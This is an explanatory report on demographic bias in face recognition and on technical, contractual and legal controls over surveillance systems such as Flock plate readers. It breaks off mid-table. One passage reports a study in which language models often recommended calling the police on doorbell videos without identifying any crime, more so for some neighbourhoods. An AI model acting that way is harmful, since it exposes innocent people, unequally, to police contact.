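Face recognition software gives every pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match when the score passes a threshold. A model trained mostly on white faces becomes good at telling white people apart. It tends to place faces from groups less common in its training data closer together, so two strangers from one of those groups get a higher score on average. Because the threshold is the same for everyone, more of those strangers are wrongly matched.

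In this invented example, two strangers from group A score 0.30 on average and two strangers from group B score 0.40. In both groups, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Threshold | False matches per million pairs, group A | False matches per million pairs, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1,350 | 22,750 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 32 | 1,350 | 43 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 32 | 110 |

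Raising the threshold reduces false matches for both groups but increases the ratio between their error rates. At 0.8, a vendor can truthfully advertise that false matches are extremely rare for everybody, even though group B has 110 times as many as the other group. The ratio starts to matter once a system makes enough comparisons for these rare errors to happen.

False negatives have their own causes. For example, an underexposed picture of a dark-skinned face contains less detail, so two pictures of the same person may score too low to match. A strict threshold can therefore remove a difference in false positive rates between groups while exposing a difference in false negative rates.

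### *Gender Shades* and the NIST tests

Public attention to demographic differences in accuracy dates largely from Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018). The study tested gender classification software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate among the three products was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The products did not identify people, so the results do not measure how often a watchlist search would go wrong. But vendors still sell gender classification; Verkada's cameras label people by "gender appearance", and BriefCam's software could filter people by sex.

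Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the study prompted the US standards institute NIST to measure how face recognition error rates differ between demographic groups. NIST's December 2019 report covered 189 algorithms and about 18 million photographs. In one-to-one comparisons, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to a hundred. They were usually highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data causes part of the gap. Differences in missed matches were much smaller. When NIST searched a database of American police photographs, false positives were highest for Black women, although a few of the most accurate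 algorithms showed no detectable gap.

Overall accuracy has improved greatly since then, but *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that differences between groups remained in NIST's latest one-to-one results. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), published by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, cites a Federation of American Scientists figure that in March 2025 the best-performing system was 358 times as likely to produce a false positive for a West African woman over 65 as for an Eastern European man between 35 and 50.

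That comparison takes two extremes from many possible groups and does not give the underlying rates. If the lower rate were one in ten million, the higher would be about one in 28,000. At a passport gate, which compares a traveller with a single photograph, few people would notice either rate. In a search against 10,000 similar faces, the lower rate would produce a false match in about one in a thousand searches, and the higher rate in almost a third of searches.

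### The test of Britain's police database

The most detailed recent evidence about a system that police use comes from Britain. After an inquiry into the murder of two schoolgirls, the Police National Database opened in 2011 so that forces could share intelligence. The Home Office, the interior ministry, added face search in 2013. Police could then search photographs taken to record arrests when investigating later crimes. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police can compare a face from CCTV, a doorbell or social media with about 19 million of these photographs, and they run around 25,000 searches a month.

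The ministry commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test the software, an algorithm from Cognitec. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test using photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. The pictures ranged from custody-style portraits to selfies. Staff searched for each picture in a database of about 180,000 police photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white women and men.

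The test included 3,513 searches for people whose picture was in the database and 3,914 for people whose picture was not. The false positive rate here is the share of searches in the second set that returned somebody.

| Threshold | Right person found, if in the database | False positive rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
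| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

The false positive rates that newspapers quoted in December 2025 (0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people) are correct for a threshold of 0.8. As the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.75 to 0.7, the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate falls from about 140 to 10 to about 4, but the difference between the two rates grows from 5 to 21 to 39 percentage points. The lowest threshold therefore looks fairest by the ratio alone, although it puts the most innocent people on the list.

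The ratio at 0.8 is also imprecise because it probably depends on a single false match among the white volunteers. These 168 people account for roughly 1,640 of the searches, and 0.04% of that is less than one search. A second false match would have halved the ratio. The gap itself is not in doubt, since a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The rate for Black women, which comes from 60 women, is also imprecise. Its standard error of 2.6 percentage points is about twice what independent searches would give, apparently because some women matched strangers in picture after picture while others never did.

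At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches, but it found 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black people who were in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.1% for people aged 42 and over and 5.2% for those in their twenties.

In a police search, a false match puts at risk the person whose old custody photograph appears on the list, not the unknown person on the CCTV. The laboratory therefore also calculated who would appear on the list if police searched for people in proportion to arrest figures from the early 2020s. At a threshold of 0.7, the top-ranked wrong candidates would divide as follows.

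| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top-ranked wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

The test cannot establish the real system's error rates. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well lit. The real database is about a hundred times larger, which raises false positive rates for everyone, and its demographic mix is far less balanced. If it resembles the arrest figures, it holds millions of white men, so a white man is compared with many more people who look like him than in the test, and the relative gap between groups is probably smaller. The laboratory also tested only the software, whereas a trained operator and an investigating officer review the real system's results.

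### The threshold that police chose

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, from internal documents, that the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council restored the old threshold a month later. In a statement carried by DESIblitz, the council's lead for the database said the council had not taken the decision lightly and had made it to protect the public from dangerous people.

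Whether that trade was reasonable depends on how many of the lost results were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost about seven correct matches in a hundred, but the drop from 56% to 14% is far steeper. Most of the lost results may have been false, in which case police gave up very little. Or poor CCTV images may score so low that the higher threshold also removed many correct matches. Forces could have settled this by counting how many leads proved right before and after the change, but neither they nor the Home Office has published such a count.

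The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. However, the Home Office said that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, and the laboratory's table shows a rate that high only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below. CaraComp, citing the police inspectorate, reports that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match, which also suggests a low threshold. The Home Office described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", but if the threshold is 0.8 or lower, those circumstances include the system's ordinary use.

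Outside oversight came late. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer published by Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), heard of it only about a week before the report came out on 4 December 2025. The ICO's deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), because the office had regularly dealt with the Home Office and police. Two elected police commissioners, speaking for their association, the APCC, concluded that forces had been using the technology without adequate safeguards.

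The government relied on human review in the meantime. Police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces were using the system. The inspectors reported on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's coverage, lists the main findings:

- Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence and needed further enquiries.
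- In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action.
- Users uploaded blurred pictures, or pictures with several faces in them.
- Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

Officers also failed to log some of their searches, so nobody can check those searches afterwards. The review by trained people that was supposed to neutralise the software's bias was therefore unreliable too.

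The replacement, an algorithm from Idemia, made no errors on the same pictures at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981 (on its own scale) in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Some differences appeared outside that range. At a very strict setting, it found 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of white and 92.5% of Black people. At a loose setting, with an overall false positive rate of 5%, only the differences between age groups were statistically significant. This is an improvement on Cognitec, whose false positives differed sharply by ethnicity at a lower overall rate of 2.7%.

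A perfect score also means the test had become too easy to reveal small differences. The test included about 1,100 searches for its 111 Black volunteers. Even if those searches were independent, a true false-match rate of up to about 0.3% would be compatible with finding no false matches. The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that it expected to have the new algorithm in operation in 2026, but in November its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that forces could adopt it from 2027. It also promised a law requiring independent bias tests and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules.

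### Rite Aid's watchlist

Shops have published far less about their systems than police have. The best-documented case is Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. The details come from a complaint the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed in December 2023.

Rite Aid built a watchlist of tens of thousands of people, often from poor CCTV stills or pictures taken on employees' phones. When the software reported a match, it alerted employees on their phones. Employees followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of friends or family, told them to leave or called the police. In one store they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In one five-day period, a single person's entry produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, in cities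 as far apart as New York and Seattle, though nobody could have visited all those stores in that time.

According to the FTC, false alerts were more likely in stores in mainly Black and mainly Asian areas than in mainly white ones. About 80% of the company's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. Black and Asian customers were therefore more likely to be scanned and more likely to be falsely flagged.

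The neighbourhood comparison is indirect because it uses the racial make-up of an area instead of the race of the people flagged. Better figures do not exist because Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before introducing it or track false matches afterwards. The company disputed the allegations but accepted a settlement that bars it for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. The British government now plans a legal code for businesses, including shops, that use face recognition against crime.

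### Arrests after a face match

By January 2025, American police had wrongly arrested at least eight people after facial recognition matches, according to a count by The Washington Post. Most of the early publicised cases involved Black people.

Detroit police investigating a theft of watches ran a still from the shop's CCTV through face recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked him out. Officers arrested him at home in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a robbery and carjacking. Face recognition software had matched her to a woman on video, and the victim then chose her photograph from a line-up.

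A line-up is not an independent check on a face recognition match. The software searches a large database for the face most similar to the one on the video, and a witness who then compares that picture with the same video, or with a memory of the same face, is likely to make the same mistake. Only evidence of another kind, such as a phone's location or an alibi, can catch the error. These errors affect people of any background, and CaraComp has covered the case of a grandmother who spent six months in jail after a wrong match.

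The racial pattern in the known cases is consistent with the laboratory test results, but eight cases are not enough to establish how much of it the software causes. Black Americans are overrepresented in police photograph databases, and lawyers and reporters choose which cases to pursue. The count of wrongful arrests is also incomplete, because suspects often never learn that face recognition played a part.

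British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, according to documents Wilding and Boffey obtained. But the inspectors found that records were missing, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none occurred, and nobody knows how many people police questioned after a wrong match. At least one person has contested a stop prompted by live cameras. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says London police detained him for 30 minutes after a false alert, and he took legal action.

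In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia (2025) argues that face recognition is too dangerous in police hands "whether it is fully accurate or not". Equal error rates across demographic groups would not answer that objection, since a perfectly accurate system could still trace everyone at a demonstration.

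### People, behaviour and typed searches

Audits of anything other than faces are scarcer and mostly older, and few of them tested commercial products. Many studies of person detection come from research on self-driving cars. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) found that standard detectors located lighter-skinned pedestrians more precisely than darker-skinned ones in American driving footage, and neither time of day nor obstructed views explained the gap. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that the largest gap was between adults and children, with children missed about 20 percentage points more often. This is a minor problem for a shop that counts visitors, but a serious one if the same detector is supposed to notice a child on a railway track.

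For typed search, the most relevant evidence concerns CLIP, the model behind Verkada's product. When OpenAI published CLIP in 2021, its researchers tested the model on portraits, using a list of labels that included animals and words such as "thief" and "suspicious person". CLIP assigned about 14% of the pictures of Black people to non-human categories, compared with less than 8% for every other group. It assigned crime-related labels to 16.5% of the pictures of men and 9.8% of those of women. Birhane and colleagues (2024) then compared open versions of CLIP trained on 400 million and on two billion captioned pictures. In the larger models, training on two billion pictures made the "criminal" label 65% more likely for Black men and 69% more likely for Latino men, while in the smaller models it made the label less likely.

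Verkada's open version was also trained on two billion images. The company's search does not necessarily have the same fault, because Verkada filters inappropriate queries and may have chosen one of the smaller models. But the finding gives buyers an obvious reason to request a test by skin colour.

Behaviour is harder to audit because people disagree about what counts as suspicious. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet videos that owners of Ring doorbells had shared, and asked whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. The models often recommended calling the police even when they had not identified a crime. Some did so less often for videos from mostly white neighbourhoods, although their input did not include the cameras' locations. The skin colour of the people in the videos made no significant difference. All three models are out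 of date and newer ones may behave differently, but a test of faces would miss this kind of unequal treatment.

No public audit by demographic group appears to exist for Verkada's person search or re-identification, Flock's searches for people, BriefCam's filters by appearance, Omnilert's gun detection or Ring's Familiar Faces. The vendors may have run these audits privately. Buyers cannot infer the results from NIST's work, because NIST tests face algorithms, not systems that find people by clothes, height or behaviour.

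A change of use, such as from reading number plates to recognising faces, can also introduce differences in accuracy between demographic groups. A plate reader makes much the same mistakes whoever is driving. Flock says it will not add face recognition, but according to a 404 Media report relayed by Bot Mutiny, another company, VIDIZMO, has offered a police official in Tennessee a platform that would search Flock's data "by face, vehicle, or object". Police who bought it would need evidence of how well it recognises faces from roadside cameras, because tests of plate reading don't measure that.

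### Have the best algorithms closed the gap?

Vendors and police often reply that these findings describe old software, and there is good evidence for part of this. Idemia's algorithm made no errors on the pictures that had exposed Cognitec's bias. The police database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current version was 5.9, and the company told Biometric Update that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. But the use of old software also means that a buyer can learn little from the best result on a public test. A national police system ran an outdated version for years, including at least two after officials learned of the bias. Rite Aid never tested its software, and a small shop is no more likely to do so.

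Good software can also produce unequal results at the wrong threshold. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested NeoFace, the NEC product that London and South Wales police use, on live cameras, searches of recorded images and checks by officers with phones. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research group at Cambridge, noted that the live system's false positives did not differ significantly by race, age or sex at a threshold of 0.6 or above. At 0.58 and 0.56, a significant imbalance appeared and more Black people were affected, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The imbalance depended on the threshold, which an operator can change. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) also reported group error rates for a rival live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, at two thresholds (55 and 40 on that product's scale). Essex Police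 paused live face recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

A very low overall error rate does not show that a system is equally accurate for all groups. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial and reported nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the error rate. Even if the count is right, nine mistakes are too few to compare groups. To find out whether false alerts fall mostly on one group, such as Aboriginal people, the police would have to test the system on volunteers, as the British laboratory did.

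Even if face recognition software makes mistakes at the same rate for everyone, people in groups that are checked more often will suffer more false matches per head. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) summarises figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained through a freedom of information request. In 2025 South Wales officers used phones to run face checks on 271 people, and 24% of them were from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7% of the area's population. A member of an ethnic minority was therefore about four times as likely as a white person to have an officer check their face, and at equal error rates would suffer about four times as many false matches. Ethnic minorities account for 11% of arrests in the area, so differences in arrests explain only a small part of the gap. The force said the figures raised concerns about disproportionality and that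 it was reviewing its approach.

Fixed cameras have the same effect through their location. London police tested permanent face recognition cameras in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026. More than a fifth of the borough's residents are Black, compared with 4% of the population of England and Wales. The Home Office credits the cameras with 173 arrests and reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, but it does not compare this with similar areas that had no cameras. Police may have had good reasons to choose Croydon, and residents there benefit if crime falls. They also bear most of the false alerts, and making the algorithm fairer will not change that while the cameras stay where they are.

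## Technical controls

Choosing a fairer algorithm or moving a camera changes who suffers from errors, but it does not stop the owner from using the system for something else. Technical controls restrict new uses through hardware, software or settings. Some make a new use impossible because the system lacks the necessary data or function. Others, such as short retention periods and keyword filters, only make it harder, and audit logs only record it. Much of the recent evidence comes from Flock's plate readers, because the company has changed its product repeatedly since 2025 and public records have let outsiders check some of the results.

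### Controls that make a new use impossible

A camera with its own processor can count passers-by, send the total and delete the pictures, so no one can later search the footage for a particular person. Portland came close to this by setting video storage to zero on its GE streetlights, which left its police no recordings to request. But this protection depended on a setting, and the high-definition cameras were still on the poles. GE's streetlight nodes had separate low-resolution cameras for the software, so a version without the high-definition ones might have counted cars while recording much less that detectives could use.

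Processing video on the camera does not protect people if the camera still sends out images, as Verkada's cameras do. Buyers need to ask what the camera stores as well as what it sends out, because San Diego's street lamp nodes could keep recording to their own drives as long as the lamps had power.

Blurring faces prevents reuse only if the system destroys the original picture. At Willesden Green, the steering group could ask for unblurred images of fare dodgers because the station's cameras still filmed everyone's face. Even if the original is destroyed, clothing can identify someone, as the French police showed when they traced a man by his T-shirt. The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy* required "privacy screens" on every streetlight camera, but these masked private property, not people on the pavement.

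Vendors can also lock or remove a function. An administrator could switch off BriefCam's face recognition, but French officers still used it at least once. Canon took the stronger measure of removing face recognition from the software it sold in France, although officers could still search by appearance.

In 2025, Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo found that object-search models can recognise individual people, and tested ways to suppress that ability. They left pictures of people out of the searchable index and trained the models to confuse one person with another. Together, these measures cut re-identification accuracy to below 2%, while the models kept 82% of their performance in finding other objects. A company that searches for lost dogs or luggage might accept that loss. But this was a laboratory result, and partial images could still defeat the safeguards. Performance also suffered in the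 French field trial, where software that could not tell people apart missed abandoned bags when a stranger stood beside them.

### Can data that nobody collected be repurposed?

Counting people on the device and keeping only the totals largely prevents later misuse of past data, because neither a warrant nor new software can recover faces the camera has deleted. Operators can still find new uses for the totals, however. If only one employee enters a building at 5 a.m., a count of one at that hour is a record of that employee's attendance.

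A promise that a camera sends only counts is a much weaker assurance about the future than about the present, because a remote update can change what the device keeps and sends. GE's contract with San Diego allowed for such updates, and BriefCam added face recognition in an ordinary new version. The value of the promise therefore depends on who can change the software.

In a cloud system, the vendor can usually alter every customer's system at once. On an isolated server, like the one in Cannes, the vendor's staff have to make changes on site, so the operator at least knows when they have been there. The Cannes trial is weak evidence that isolation prevents repurposing, since the law also banned most other uses. Isolation also prevents vendors from repairing security faults quickly.

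A buyer could require its approval for each update and an automatic notice to a regulator when a new function appears. CNIL asked the French police for a similar control, a lock that would send a warning if anyone reversed it. The most durable protection is a sensor with too little resolution to record a face, because software cannot recover detail that the sensor never captured.

### Retention periods and sharing settings

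Early deletion limits how far back anyone can look. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told the trade magazine *Security Management* for its article "Clocking Flock" that New Hampshire's law on plate readers has the data deleted within minutes. Police can still receive an alert when a stolen car passes, but they cannot reconstruct a driver's movements over the previous month.

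In August 2026, Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, justified the change by noting that over 90% of searches without a full plate take place within a week. That figure excludes full-plate searches, the kind someone would use to follow a known person.

If every customer adopted the new retention period, the number of stored scans would fall by about three-quarters. But existing customers keep their current periods unless they choose to change them, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that agencies can extend retention to a year with approval from an elected official or governing body. Searches often reach back further than a week. In *Disproportionate by Default*, Van Pelt used the logs on Have I Been Flocked to calculate an average search range of just over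 18 days. One search about a theft from a Lowe's store covered 366 days.

Flock will also offer Evidence Mode, which preserves records for active investigations. The ACLU (2026), which recommends deletion after 48 hours, called the shorter default a possible step in the right direction. It warned that if Evidence Mode preserves everything a search touches, rather than only the records police identify as evidence, Flock could keep data longer than before.

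Sharing is also off by default, so only the customer that paid for a camera can search it at first. But US Senator Wyden of Oregon wrote to Langley that 75% of Flock's police customers had joined National Lookup by August 2025 (Wyden, 2025). They joined because it gave them access to every other member's cameras.

Some police forces that kept their settings narrow still lost control of them. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) reports that Flock switched on nationwide searching for the city's first camera between August and November 2024 without the police knowing. Statewide search was also active on 29 of the 30 cameras until police discovered it in January 2026. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board put the total at about 600,000 unauthorised searches by more than 250 California agencies. As in Pflugerville, most of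 these were probably wide searches for cars that had never been in the city. The police chief shut off the cameras, and the council ended the contract.

An audit in Oxnard, California, found that the vendor had enabled a nationwide query although the city's setting was "California only" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio city workers are covering automated license plate readers with trash bags*).

In an email to California police, Flock Safety (2026) listed changes from March to June 2025 that disabled National Lookup across the state and blocked new sharing with out-of-state agencies. The company said that neither customers nor its own staff could now enable such sharing. This block is stronger than a checkbox, but Mountain View's case does not show how well it works, because the city's nationwide access ended before Flock introduced it. The changes did not address unapproved access by agencies within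 California.

### Stated reasons and keyword filters

Since mid-2025, Flock has offered filters that check the reason an officer gives for a search. If the reason contains a blocked term, such as one about immigration or reproductive healthcare, the search returns nothing from the protected cameras. Thomas (2025), Flock's communications chief, wrote that the filter "does not waver" when someone attempts a prohibited search.

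The filter works when officers openly state a prohibited purpose, as many did in early 2025, but it cannot detect a purpose that an officer omits or misstates. In a national log of 11.4 million searches over six months, about 14.5% gave only the word "investigation" and 22,743 gave only a full stop, according to the Wisconsin Examiner's *Waukesha Sheriff’s Flock Cameras Raise Questions* (2025). These entries, more than 1.6 million in total, contained almost no information for the filter to check. Wyden, whose staff questioned Flock about the filters, concluded that they did not meaningfully protect Oregonians. He also found that one optional safeguard had weakened another, because officers whose agencies required a case number did not have to give any reason when they searched other agencies' cameras. Flock removed that option in August 2025, shortly after his office asked about it.

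Cleveland police turned on the immigration filter on 17 November 2025, and it appears to have had little effect. Before then, nearly 2,000 immigration searches had covered the city's cameras that year, according to Signal Cleveland, or very roughly 190 a month. In the 31 days from 28 December, the log still showed 163, according to *Records show Cleveland’s Flock network used for immigration searches*, a cleveland.com article reposted by IRTF Cleveland. News 5 Cleveland counted 168.

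The city said Flock had mistakenly connected fire and ambulance drones to the national network, and that the searches reached only the drones, which cannot read plates. Flock said it had shared no images. The city's explanation may be right, but a city spokesman said the mistake lasted a few days, while the log covered a month, and the published reports do not show whether the searches were close together. Officials had assured residents that such searches could not happen and took months to notice them. By July, police had disabled all searches by outside agencies, a control that does not depend on the reason given for a search.

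Elsewhere in Ohio, safeguards failed because cities had not set them up properly. Shaker Heights had never turned on its filter, and activists found hundreds of immigration searches. Dayton banned the use of its data for immigration enforcement, but staff did not implement the restrictions correctly, and more than 7,000 such searches followed. The city suspended the programme, and workers covered all 72 fixed cameras with bin bags.

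In December 2025, Flock replaced the open text box with a compulsory menu of offences, adapted from the categories in US crime statistics. *Offense Type Dropdown* (Thomas, 2025) says that officers who choose "Other" must type a reason, while for other choices the text is optional unless the agency requires it. The menu makes searches easier to group, which reporters at RANGE Media had struggled to do with 2.3 million searches of Spokane County's cameras because officers misspelled so many words. But it also removes detail. The public learned about the Texas search concerning an abortion because a deputy mentioned the abortion in the text box, and a menu would probably have recorded the search as a missing person case.

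The ACLU objects that a menu gives officers a list of acceptable answers whether or not they are true. After the change, Cleveland's logs still contained thousands of searches labelled "other-investigation" or "other-other". In September, Collins (2026) reported in *‘I don’t remember the case number leave me alone’* that officers were still giving bogus reasons.

Flock has promised to require a case code for every police search by the end of 2026, except in emergencies, which an administrator must review. A case code could be more useful than a typed reason, but only if a supervisor compares it with a real file. The company is also introducing a filter that lets a city accept searches for some offences, such as car theft, and refuse others. The filter relies on the offence the officer selects, so it has the same weakness as the keyword filter.

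### Audit logs

Logs have exposed more repurposing than any other control, usually after it had become routine. The sheriff's department in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, told reporters that its policy prohibited any use of Flock outside legitimate criminal investigations. The Wisconsin Examiner analysed the department's log and found 62 searches related to evictions. A spokesman said that deputies wanted to know whether former tenants might be nearby when they carried out court orders. The safety concern is understandable, but this is a new function for a crime-fighting tool, and logging did not prevent it. EFF analysed millions of searches and also found that police had moved far beyond specific investigations.

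In April 2026, Flock introduced Audit Assistance, which automatically reviews searches. It flags unusual patterns, such as repeated searches for one vehicle or searches by an off-duty officer. Augusta CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026) named Fairfax County, Virginia, as an early test user. About one in four agencies had turned the feature on when The Washington Post asked in the summer. In August, Langley said more than a third had, and announced that it would become mandatory by the end of the year. Flock will also automatically suspend a user's access when their searches meet its criteria for abnormal behaviour.

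Flock said that police in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the tool flagged their searches, which is some evidence that it catches offenders. But the ACLU pointed out that without knowing the true amount of misuse, nobody can tell whether the tool finds 95% of offenders or 5%. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the tool should not replace human auditing until there is evidence that it works. An independent evaluator could get that evidence by adding staged improper searches to a log and counting how many the tool flags.

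Audits by police forces face a similar difficulty. *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (Abusaid, 2026) reports that Atlanta reviewed 115,578 searches by its officers and flagged about 79 (0.07%) for further review. Some of those 79 may have been proper, and the rest of the searches may include improper ones with a believable reason, which an auditor can detect only by checking the case file. Such reviews still have value. In Lynn, Massachusetts, an audit led the department to place two officers on leave (Institute for Justice, 2026).

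Logs must also be kept long enough for someone to review them. Flock had kept no records for the months when federal agencies could search Mountain View's camera, so it could not determine whether the agencies obtained any plates. Entries can also name the wrong person when users share passwords, as Wyden said some local officers had done with federal agents. In August 2026, Flock made multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, compulsory. This should make such sharing harder.

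Logs are sensitive because they show whom the police are looking for. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reported that several departments had released logs without redacting the plates. Have I Been Flocked then made more than 2.3 million plates searchable, which put active investigations at risk. Flock responded by removing some information from the logs. Since 11 December 2025, the log of outside agencies' searches has omitted officers' names, plates and vehicle details, according to a police reply quoted in Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*.

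The change protects investigations but makes it harder for a city to notice when an outside officer repeatedly searches for the same car. The former girlfriend of Braselton's police chief learned from Have I Been Flocked that he had searched for her hundreds of times, though he had led her to believe he had done it once. Other victims may no longer be able to find out that way.

### A filter against misread plates

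To limit errors, Flock's software also gives every plate reading a confidence score, compares both the plate and the issuing state with the hot list, and withholds alerts when confidence is low. Langley wrote that fewer than nine in every million alerts led to an error that a person reported.

That count leaves out unreported errors, and Security Management could not verify it. It is also very hard to reconcile with Roseville, California, where misread plates caused roughly 1,000 alerts in two years. At Flock's rate, that many errors would take more than 110 million alerts. Flock may have improved the filter since then, but a customer would have to count its own wrong alerts to know.

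### The controls compared

"No field evidence found" marks controls without a documented deployment that tests them.

| Control | Mechanism | Documented case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Makes a new use impossible** | | | |
| Counts only | Device sends totals and stores no video | Portland's streetlights | Left police no recordings to request; relied on a setting |
| Blurring | Software hides faces | Willesden Green | Managers asked for unblurred images after about six months |
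| Removing a function | Vendor deletes it from the software | BriefCam in France | Ended face recognition; search by appearance remained |
| Suppressing recognition of people | Changes to the model and its index | Laboratory tests only | No field evidence found |
| Isolated server | No outside connection | Cannes | Prevented remote changes; legal bans also applied |
| **Makes a new use harder** | | | |
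| Administrator's lock | Administrator switches a function off | BriefCam before 2024 | Failed; the function was on by default |
| Buyer approves updates | New functions need consent | None | No field evidence found |
| Short retention | System deletes records early | New Hampshire; Flock's seven-day default | No field evidence found on repurposing |
| Sharing off by default | Customer must open its cameras | Flock | 75% of police customers joined National Lookup; Flock enabled wider access in Mountain View and Oxnard |
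| Keyword filter | Software blocks certain stated reasons | Cleveland | Disputed; cannot detect vague or false reasons |
| Offence menu | Officer must choose a category | Cleveland | Thousands of searches still labelled "other" |
| Compulsory case code | Search must refer to a file | Flock, promised for the end of 2026 | No field evidence found |
| Automatic lockout | Software suspends unusual users | Flock, announced August 2026 | No field evidence found |
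| **Records a new use** | | | |
| Audit log | System stores each search | Waukesha County | Exposed eviction searches afterwards |
| Audit Assistance | Software flags unusual searches | Albany, Georgia | Five officers fired; detection rate unknown |
| **Reduces errors** | | | |
| Confidence filter | Software withholds doubtful alerts | Roseville | 71% of certain alerts came from misread plates |

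## Contracts, vendor promises and legal limits

Flock opened Mountain View's first camera to nationwide searches without telling the police, which left the city with only the protections the company had agreed to in writing. A buyer can enforce a contract, and a statute can let regulators, courts or the people on camera enforce its limits, but a promise on a company's website may not be enforceable by anyone.

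### What a city can enforce against Flock

Two agreements show how much the wording varies. Monroe, Washington, signed a two-year agreement with Flock Safety in March 2025 for 22 plate readers, at about $140,000 before tax. Dunwoody, a suburb of Atlanta, renegotiated its terms after staff noticed that its Flock contracts conflicted (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The Dunwoody wording below comes from the version of Flock Safety's *Master Services Agreement* that the site Have I Been Flocked posted before the council's vote, so the signed text may differ in places.

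| Subject | Monroe, 2025 | Dunwoody, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Data "belong to and are retained solely by Customer" | City keeps "sole and exclusive ownership of all Customer Data" |
| Permitted use | "awareness, prevention, and prosecution of crime, bona fide investigations and evidence gathering" | "a legitimate public safety and/or business purpose" |
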